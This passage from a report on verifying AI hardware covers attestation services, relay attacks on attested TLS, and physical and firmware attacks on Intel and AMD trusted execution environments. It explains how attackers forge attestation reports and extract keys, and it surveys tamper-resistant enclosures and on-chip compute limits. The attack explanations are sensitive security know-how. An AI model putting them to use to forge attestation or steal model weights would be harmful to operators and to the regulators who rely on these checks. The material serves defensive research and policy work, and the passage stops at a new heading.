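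The rest of the process depends on the CPU. With AMD processors, the proxy sends a fresh nonce each time it fetches the key, verifies the CPU's report itself, and relies on NVIDIA's online service to verify the GPU. The proxy downloads the reference values from a public repository and accepts them only with a valid signature, which ties each release to Rekor, a public log. With Intel processors, an Intel service verifies the attestation and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. Customers can ask for proof that this service ran unmodified inside Intel's own SGX enclaves, which helps against a rogue employee but does little for anyone who distrusts Intel as a company.

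Cohere says that the software inside the virtual machine is open source and reproducibly built, so that customers can check what runs there without relying on Cohere's word. They still have to trust or inspect the proxy, which also comes from Cohere and makes the final decision.

Apple and Alibaba have built comparable services with different designs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute as running on dedicated Apple chips, with measured start-up, hardware attestation and public scrutiny of the software. Apple thus makes both the chips that sign the reports and the software they measure, whereas Cohere's customers rely on signatures from NVIDIA and either AMD or Intel. Alibaba Cloud's service uses confidential virtual machines behind a gateway that decrypts the outer connection.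 The client, like Cohere's proxy, therefore adds a second layer of encryption that only the virtual machine can remove.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for cases like the hospital's, where valuable weights leave the developer's servers. It lets the developer state the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. "WCM protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security, whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

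Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange in which the protected program first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU, and the GPU where the policy requires it, then produce evidence that binds together the challenge, the program's measurement and a transport key. The broker verifies the signatures and certificates, checks that the certificates have not been revoked and that the evidence is fresh, and then encrypts the model key for that one launch. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

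OPAQUE released the standard as a developer preview, with a software kit and a public suite of 91 test cases. The cases test the protocol's logic with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 cases is evidence that the code follows the specification, but developers still have to test the machine they want to trust. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers.

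Like other forms of attestation, the standard does not protect against keys stolen from a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

### Relaying a genuine report

A genuine report can also mislead if it comes from a machine other than the one being checked. In 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that this could happen with a popular method of combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections.

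A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The client picks a secret number x and the server a secret number y, and they exchange gˣ and gʸ, from which nobody knows a feasible way to recover x or y. Both sides can then compute

$$(g^y)^x = (g^x)^y = g^{xy}$$

and derive the session's encryption keys from it. The server proves its identity by signing the handshake with a separate key. In the variant that Sardar's team studied, called intra-handshake attestation, the server includes its attestation report in the handshake.

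Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, used this method until 2026. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain its design in *TLS and TEEs*. The client sent a nonce n, and the server created a fresh signing key with public half P. The chip then signed a report containing SHA3-512(P ‖ n). The report authenticated P but was not linked to y, and therefore not to the keys that would encrypt the prompt.

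Attackers who obtain the private half of P and can intercept the connection can forward the client's nonce to the real machine, which returns a valid, fresh report. They then choose their own y, sign the handshake with the stolen key and present the report as their own. Every check succeeds, and the client encrypts its prompt with keys that the attackers know. If they pass the prompt to the real service and return its answer, the user has no reason to suspect anything.

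Sardar and colleagues searched for such attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyses a formal model of a protocol. They tried seven ways of binding the report to the connection. Four used a single input: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value computed early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these inputs. None of the seven prevented relaying, partly because the key that encrypts application data does not exist until after the server has sent its report. The flaw in Cocos AI is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

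The relay attack also affected Meta's Private Processing. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the system originally relied on the TLS nonce alone and did not ensure that attestation reports were fresh. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it without formal methods and missed the attack. Meta later revised its specification to use an attestation nonce and the server's public key, one of the combinations that failed.

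### Replies and fixes

The severity of the attack depends mainly on how hard it is to get the private key. Miladinovic and colleagues, writing for Cocos AI, accepted the finding but stressed that the key must first leak from the TEE. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) likewise rates the attack's complexity as high. Sardar and colleagues reply that attackers might not need to break into protected memory, because software inside the virtual machine could create a predictable key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, returned poor random numbers while signalling success. A valid report would not reveal the problem, because the chip signs whatever public key the software supplies.

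How long the key remains in use also matters. Cocos AI created a new key for each connection, so a thief would have had to act very quickly. Some other designs attest a long-lived key, so an attacker who stole it could impersonate the service until somebody replaced the key.

Steve Van Lare of Anjuna, a confidential computing vendor, objected to headlines that called the whole technology broken. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw lies in one protocol design, and that the chips and their reports still work as intended. This is right about the scope of the finding. Van Lare proposes attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. This would stop an impostor who lacks the secret but not one who has stolen it, so the scheme still relies on the assumption that Sardar's team questioned.

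Sardar and colleagues recommend completing the handshake before attestation. Cocos AI adopted this approach in version 0.9.0. As Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain, both sides first establish an ordinary TLS session and derive a value E from its secrets and the client's nonce. The chip then signs a report containing

$$\text{Hash}(P \,\|\, E).$$

An attacker who has stolen P's private half can still start a session with the client, but that session has a different E from the attacker's session with the real machine, so the relayed report no longer matches. The verifier must still be correct. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two critical advisories about its intra-handshake code, one of them about a verifier that could accept AMD reports with this field empty or missing.

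Other suppliers also responded. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own implementation in July, and one draft internet standard was withdrawn a day later. Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues' own analysis that month, Meta's service and Contrast were still vulnerable.

Gu, Chen and colleagues propose TLSLatch, a system that requires no changes to existing applications. It attests the server's key-exchange value, gʸ, for the current session, and software on the client's machine holds back outgoing data until the attestation check succeeds. Small requests took 57–66% less time than with a design that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

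These changes tie the report to the connection, but the user still doesn't know where the machine is. An attacker could run approved software on a genuine chip at home, where nobody would stop them from physically tampering with it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that each organisation certify the unique identifiers of the chips it manages. The verifier checks the identifier in the report against the certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. A report forged with a key stolen from another machine would also fail, because the manufacturer's certificate links that key to the chip it came from.

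Users would need a trustworthy way to get the certificates, and Sakurai leaves the problem of distributing them efficiently to others. The scheme also assumes that attackers have no physical access to the organisation's machines. It could therefore help a user who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings, but it would not protect the developer in the example from a hospital that opens its own server.

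## How secure execution environments have been broken

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that a hobbyist could intercept a server's memory traffic for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory and observes or alters the traffic. A hospital that wanted to open its own server and read a developer's weights would therefore no longer need expensive equipment. Earlier research had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000, and companies that relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs) had argued that such attacks worked only in a laboratory.

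Other attacks from 2025 and 2026 need no physical access, because the operator's software can interfere with the chip's protections. Each attack breaks an assumption behind the security guarantees. Designers had assumed that encrypted memory reveals nothing useful, that data read from memory is current, that a chip can start up safely on a hostile host, and that the root key stays inside the chip.

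### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. If K is the encryption key, a the address and v the value, the memory stores

$$C = E_K(a, v).$$

The encryption uses no other inputs, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can tell when a value recurs at that address.

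This is a serious weakness. Suppose a program processes a secret number two bits at a time. It first prepares four values, one for each possible pair of bits, and writes them in order to the same memory slot. An eavesdropper records the ciphertext of each.

| Pair of bits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | A4 | 1F | 93 | 5C |

The program then uses the same slot to fetch the values it needs, and the eavesdropper sees 1F, 93 and 5C. The eavesdropper can therefore tell, without knowing K, that the secret is 01 10 11, or 27 in decimal.

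Chuang and colleagues applied this principle to Intel's attestation. Both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and the newer TDX, rely on a small Intel-signed program that holds a signing key certified for that particular chip. To sign something, the program picks a secret number k and processes it in chunks with the help of a prepared table, much as in the example. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

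$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n.$$

Here d is the private key, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can solve for d, so the team needed to observe only one signature.

The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. The team modified the kernel so that the relevant data would pass through the memory module they were watching. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as a three-minute attack. The Intel machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation rated it fully trusted.

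AMD's recent server chips offer "ciphertext hiding", which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not protect the wires between the processor and the memory. Researchers recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server, even though the machine's cryptographic library was written to resist timing attacks.

Before TEE.fail, two similar attacks worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap, from a team that overlapped with TEE.fail's, also built a dictionary of ciphertexts. Battering RAM altered the memory traffic so that a protected address and an unprotected one led to the same place in memory, which let the attacker reach protected data through the unprotected address. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work.

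Intel's earlier SGX for consumer chips resisted attacks of this kind because its encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave this up to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told them that microcode updates, which patch the processor's internal instructions, cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel now plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX. TDX also encrypts memory deterministically, so the switch won't prevent these attacks.

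### What one stolen key can do

Someone with a stolen attestation key can satisfy a developer's key broker without a TEE. The thief copies an approved measurement, adds the broker's nonce and a transport key of their own, and signs the result. A remote verifier has only the report, the signature and the public key, so the forgery passes the same signature check as a genuine report. The broker then encrypts the model key with the thief's transport key, and the thief can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

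The thief can also reuse the key on any number of machines. An operator under inspection could buy one server of the right type, extract its key in private and use it to vouch for racks of unprotected machines, without putting an interposer in the servers that the inspector cares about. The certificate identifies the chip, so a verifier might become suspicious if thousands of machines shared one identity, but could easily miss a handful.

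NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are affected because they depend on the CPU's TEE. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU's isolation or stealing its keys. As in the relay attacks on TLS, the GPU report was genuine but described the wrong machine. The team tested two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

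An interposer can also expose an application's own secrets, so better protection for attestation keys would not be enough. The team extracted a private key directly from an SGX enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts' data confidential, and used it to obtain the master key shared by the whole network. A server that holds the decryption key for a model's weights is presumably vulnerable to a similar attack.

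### Old data still decrypts

Memory encryption on servers also takes no account of time. If D is the decryption function,

$$D_K(a, E_K(a, v)) = v$$

whether the processor wrote the data a second ago or last week. Suppose a memory slot contains "access allowed" and a program overwrites it with "access refused". If an attacker stops the new value from reaching memory, the old ciphertext stays in place. The processor later reads "access allowed" and sees no error.

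The missing guarantee is freshness, meaning that data read from memory is the latest version written there. To provide it, a processor would have to track the current version of every memory block in a place the attacker cannot alter, which takes substantial resources on servers with a terabyte of memory to protect.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer board that makes memory discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The parts cost $159, excluding research and labour. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop's board runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator's customers might notice. An attacker can install the board within minutes and do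 the rest through software, but must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.

On TDX, the researchers targeted the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into locations in physical memory. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only trusted firmware edit them. The firmware fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps older contents that the attacker has prepared. The attacker's virtual machine can then map its memory onto any physical address. The researchers report that this step works every time.

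To read a victim's memory, they used this access to corrupt the setting that forbids debugging. The attacker's machine has a different encryption key from the victim's, so whatever it writes there decrypts to random bits. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, which gives a 97% chance of success within five independent attempts. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory unencrypted and restore the original ciphertext afterwards. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

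Forging a report is simpler. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaces its launch measurement with that of an approved program. This machine's records are encrypted under the attacker's own key, so the attacker has no randomness to overcome. The Intel chip then signs the false measurement with its genuine key, so a remote verifier can't detect the forgery by checking for stolen keys.

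DDRop also works against SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, since neither checks freshness. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* says that the attack has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

### Starting up on a hostile host

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which lists who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security co-processor in the chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), sets up the table when the machine starts. The table is in ordinary memory, so the PSP's writes must cross AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. The motherboard's start-up firmware (UEFI or BIOS) configures part of this network. The operator can replace that firmware, and AMD tells its customers not to trust it.

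*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that hostile firmware could misroute the PSP's writes so that they never reached the table. The PSP still reported that SEV-SNP had started correctly. With the table blank, the hypervisor could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack has a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and AMD has issued patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips.

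Mior, also from ETH Zurich, corrupts the table through a separate flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attack diverts the PSP's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card, which could return the expected values when the PSP checked its work. They then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so its reports described the harmless software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that their debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a single Zen 5 processor, even with ciphertext hiding on. The team believes that Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but could not test them.

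The hypervisor is allowed to have the PSP move or encrypt certain data. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) exploited this by changing where an address leads, which made the PSP alter security settings that the hypervisor had no permission to touch. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips and always succeeded. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse*, had corrupted the Reverse Map Table by exploiting a gap in its protection during start-up. Giersfeld and colleagues argue that attacks through the interconnect form a class of their own and call for changes to the architecture as well as individual patches, and the quick succession of attacks supports their argument.

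### Data left inside the processor

A hypervisor and a confidential virtual machine share the same processor, even if the hypervisor cannot read the virtual machine's memory. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that exploits data left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used values. The hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has cached part of the machine's saved state. An AMD processor finds cached data quickly by using a short hash of the address as a first guess. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker's read can briefly pick up a value that belongs to the virtual machine. The attacker then works out the value from timing measurements.

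The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key. They had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the program until the key appeared.

In the StackWarp attack, a hypervisor interferes with a running program by using an undocumented control bit to shift the pointer to the virtual machine's working data. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), researchers at Germany's CISPA institute recovered an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. The attack requires hyperthreading, in which two programs share one processor core, so an operator can prevent it by turning hyperthreading off for sensitive work. AMD released microcode fixes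 for most affected server chips in 2025.

### The root key of EPYC Milan

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a chip could regain a verifier's trust after a firmware flaw. Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a different signing key for each firmware version. In simplified form,

$$S_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad S_{i-1} = H(S_i),$$

where H is a hash function and version i gets its key from Sᵢ. Flawed firmware at version 5 can compute the secrets for versions 4 and below, but cannot reverse H to reach version 6. After an update, the verifier simply rejects version 5.

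Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which operators can do remotely through a server's management controller. They loaded old, flawed firmware to run their own code on the security processor. The chip stopped this code from reading the root seed but not from changing it. By changing individual bits and checking whether the derived key also changed, they worked out the original seed. A second method made the chip accept their own firmware labelled as version 255. Either way, they could forge reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

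In April 2026 AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier vulnerability it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on it, but the vulnerability is in code permanently built into the chip, and an operator can always go back to the old firmware. AMD's original fix left this possible and relied on the hash chain to limit the attacker to an old version's key. Shen and Qin's attack removes that limit, so verifiers who distrust an operator have little reason to accept any report from a Milan chip. Newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the earlier vulnerability.

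| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the researchers obtained | Reported reliability | State of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Access to VM memory, forged reports | 100% | Patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Access to VM memory, forged reports | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | Security firmware dated August 2026, full platform firmware due in December |
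| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Register values and a disk key | Key recovered from a specially prepared VM | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware due in November |
| Milan key extraction | Host software and stored firmware | Root seed, forged reports for any version | Two separate methods worked | AMD saw no need for action |

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposers work. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to protect integrity or freshness against someone with physical access, and it declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on newer servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies responded to DDRop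 the same way.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, defend this boundary but acknowledge that it is awkward, because the company that houses a server usually runs its hypervisor too. SEV-SNP's design assumes that company will not attack the hardware physically, but treats it as untrusted in everything else. This may be a sensible compromise for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud provider. A hacker who takes over the hypervisor remotely cannot install an interposer, and a provider with many customers has strong reasons to keep its technicians honest. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an insider, somebody who handles the hardware in transit, or a government that compels access could still install one.

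The compromise fails when the verifier wants to check the operator. The hospital from the earlier example can open its own server whenever it likes, and so can an AI company that has promised a regulator to run only approved models in its own data centre. In both cases the vendors ask the verifier to assume that the operator will not tamper with the machine, which is part of what the verifier wanted evidence about. Attestation is still useful against operators who would cut corners in software but never open a server. It is weak evidence when the operator is a covert adversary, who can easily afford a $159 board and whose tampering may leave no trace.

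The vendors' argument also doesn't apply to Fabricked, Mior or Skyfall. These attacks require only control of the host software, which confidential computing is supposed to protect against. AMD has treated them as vulnerabilities and issued fixes.

### Updates, integrity checks and revocation

Firmware updates are the best defense against attacks by the host, but only if verifiers require them. An operator who wants to read a customer's data has no reason to install an update, so the verifier's policy has to reject reports from older versions. Updates also take time to reach customers. The Mior attack was published in November 2026, a month before AMD planned to give the full platform firmware to server makers, who then have to pass it on to their customers.

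Intel recommends TDX's cryptographic integrity mode against physical attacks. The mode is an option on its 5th Generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It checks that data was written with the right encryption key, so one virtual machine can no longer corrupt another's records unnoticed. This would stop DDRop from switching a victim into debug mode. It does not stop the forged measurement, because in that attack the attacker changes a virtual machine encrypted under the attacker's own key. It also probably does little against TEE.fail, which only reads the traffic. The mode is probably worth turning on where available, but a valid report from a machine that uses it can still be false.

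AMD has also started to address some physical attacks despite its stated policy. Its firmware now checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and the attestation report includes the result. Battering RAM evades this kind of check by switching on the duplicate addresses after start-up.

When a key is known to be stolen, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. But the theft is hard to detect, because the thief can forge reports without touching the original machine again. Revocation does not stop DDRop's forged measurements, which carry a legitimate signature. Any operator can extract the seeds of its own Milan chips, so revoking the few keys that researchers have published would leave the rest of that generation open to abuse.

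### Certifying where a machine is

A verifier can address physical attacks by asking for evidence that the machine is somewhere attackers can't reach. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only chips known to be in secure locations. Several schemes now do this by linking a chip's unique identifier to an owner or a building.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for each of its machines, but they work only with SGX and TDX. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies the provider, but only with SEV-SNP. TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal described earlier, works with Intel, AMD and Arm chips. It also lets an organisation withdraw its certificate for a compromised machine immediately, without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke a key.

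All three make a key stolen from an uncertified server much less useful, but none protects against an owner who tampers with their own certified machine. On Milan, the owner could extract a certified chip's root seed through software, without opening the case, and then forge reports with an identifier that the verifier accepts.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to avoid relying on one organisation. Several independent members maintain a public, signed registry that links chips to physical locations, and nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. Before the members vote on adding a machine, they need evidence of its location, such as a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers this costly compared with TEE Anchor, but it prevents an operator from vouching for itself. The registry can only show that a machine is in a particular building, so the verifier still has to trust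 the people who work there.

Another approach, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties the TEE to a separate security chip in the data centre. This slows verification, since obtaining the chip's signed report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The chip is also another component for attackers to target.

These schemes work best when the operator under suspicion doesn't run the data centre. If a start-up serves a model on machines rented from a cloud company that the user trusts, a certificate from that company addresses most of the weakness that TEE.fail and DDRop exposed, because the start-up has no physical access to the hardware. An AI developer that runs its own data centres is a harder case, but a regulator could station inspectors there or require hardware that detects an intrusion and erases its keys.

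## Tamper-resistant hardware designed for AI verification

Hardware that erases its keys when someone breaks into it has been on sale for decades. IBM's 4758, a sealed coprocessor that stores keys and runs code, came out in 1998, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. It earned the highest rating, level 4, under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Researchers later extracted a key from a 4758 by exploiting its software, without opening the enclosure.

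Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four level 4 devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, but thought a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They could not estimate what this would cost per device, which matters a great deal to a verifier worried about tampering with thousands of machines.

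### How an enclosure detects tampering

The walls of a sealed device may contain a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth across the whole surface, and a circuit inside keeps measuring its resistance or capacitance. If an attacker drills through the casing to attach a probe to a chip, the drill damages the conductor, the reading changes, and the circuit raises an alarm. Other sensors detect attacks that leave the walls intact, such as lasers, radiation, rapid temperature changes and voltage glitches. A voltage glitch is a brief disturbance of the power supply, timed to make the chip skip a step such as checking a firmware signature. The sensors need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the machine.

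A physically unclonable function (PUF) works without a battery. Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between chips, and a PUF measures them to produce a key unique to each chip. The key therefore doesn't have to sit in storage, where an attacker with a scanner might find it. Engineers could also derive the key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so that drilling through the wall destroys the key and the device can no longer sign reports or decrypt data. However, producing the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. The key also passes through ordinary wires and registers during use, where a probe might read it.

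The right response to tampering depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to steal secrets, the device should erase its keys and data. The verifier also has to learn of the tampering, so that nobody trusts the machine again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any accelerator whose signal stops.

Erasing keys does less to stop an owner who wants to run the accelerator without restrictions, because the chip can still compute. Petrie and Aarne list ways to disable the chip permanently. A capacitor that discharges into critical circuits might work as an add-on to existing boards. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, would have to be designed into the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, describes tests that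 physically destroyed an older NVIDIA GPU. Some attempts failed, and the method would need explosives permits and certified containment.

### Heat, cables and repairs

AI accelerators are hard to seal because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one, with the cooler inside, has to let the heat out through its walls. Air cooling requires holes, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight line into the enclosure. Radio sensing could detect changes to the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

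Data also has to cross the boundary, and needs encryption when it does. An H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with other GPUs over NVLink. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. As a share of the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, this comes to

$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%.$$

Encrypting all traffic between the GPU and its memory would add about 11% overhead, so it is more efficient to put the memory inside the enclosure as well. Dedicated circuits might reduce that overhead.

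Repairs are a problem because a sealed enclosure should stay closed. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% for a box of eight and 1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 98% for a rack of 72. Operators could include spare accelerators, which is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where a central network connects the GPUs, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes through it. Large enclosures are still quicker to develop because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but an attacker who opens one reaches every accelerator inside.

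Tamper-evident seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear materials, avoid some of these difficulties. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting such methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the methods could be deployed in one to three years. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without leaving a trace.

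### AMD's Versal TR

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced a commercial chip with built-in physical protection. Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, so removing the lid exposes the bare silicon on the back. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that an attacker who thins the back can watch the transistors switch or cause faults with a laser, without disturbing the protective meshes on the other side.

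AMD's Versal TR parts have a second die full of sensors, bonded over the entire back of the main one. It detects physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting if somebody tampers with or removes the protection. An additional glitch detector covers simultaneous glitches on two power supplies. AMD says that "cryptographic binding" links the two dies but has not explained the term. TechRadar takes it to mean that an attacker could not swap in a substitute shield.

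In a press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD promises samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. Independent laboratories can't test the protection before then. AMD warns in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods.

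These chips combine Arm processors, programmable logic and small AI engines for uses such as defence systems, network equipment and industrial control. They are not data-centre GPUs, and the fastest reaches 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's figure. AMD's server processors are also unaffected, and their threat model still excludes physical attacks. For AI verification, a chip like this might be most useful as a small, well-protected device that checks what a larger accelerator is doing.

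### Mechanisms on the accelerator

Some proposals would build verification checks into the accelerator itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware-enabled mechanisms that could report how much computation a training run used, which accelerators worked together and where a chip is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes signed certificates that link a trained model to the code and data that produced it. The chip would have to permanently refuse unapproved firmware so that an operator could not skip or delete a certificate.

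The main enforcement tool is offline licensing. A chip works for a limited time and then needs a new licence, signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. The regulator could withhold the licence until the operator shows that its recent workloads followed the rules. Licences can arrive by any channel, even on a disk, so the chip needs no internet connection. They can also require a minimum firmware version, but an operator with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule until it has to renew, up to three months later.

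Manufacturers might be able to add licensing to existing chips through firmware. For mechanisms that need new silicon, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A separate guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work, and a secure enclosure protects both. In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect them and block forbidden workloads. It can also issue a signed certificate that a workload met a rule, without revealing the model. The guarantee processor would be open source and much simpler than the accelerator,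 so that rival parties could audit it.

Suppose a rule limits the number of operations that may go into one model. Each guarantee processor keeps a log L with an entry for every accelerator s whose work could have influenced its data, and it attaches the log to everything it sends. On receiving another log, it keeps the larger value for each entry:

$$L(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L(s),\, L_{\text{in}}(s)\big), \qquad \text{total} = \sum_s L(s).$$

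If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, both logs add up to 3,000. If each accelerator kept only a running total instead, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own 2,000 twice. A log covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping a run, saving the model and loading it again as new data. The guarantee processor could therefore require that an auditor vouch for incoming data, or that the data be several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

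Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify, because it already handles traffic between servers and some operators replace it with their own. The module that manages a server would be easier to swap, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily falsify what it reads. A network card alone would miss traffic that stays inside a server, so it would also need to read the GPU's memory. Because NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory, an operator could not simply combine that mode with the modified card.

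Petrie and Aarne put the development cost at $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could take two to four years if integration is easy, but otherwise it would have to wait for new accelerators. They suggest that flexHEG should aim to add no more than about 1–2% to costs in typical cases, or 5% where regulations require it, but nobody has measured the real cost. The prototype they mention only takes high-resolution power measurements. Their list of future work still includes having outside experts try to break the enclosure, the processor and the automated checks.

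### Monitoring devices kept apart from the chips

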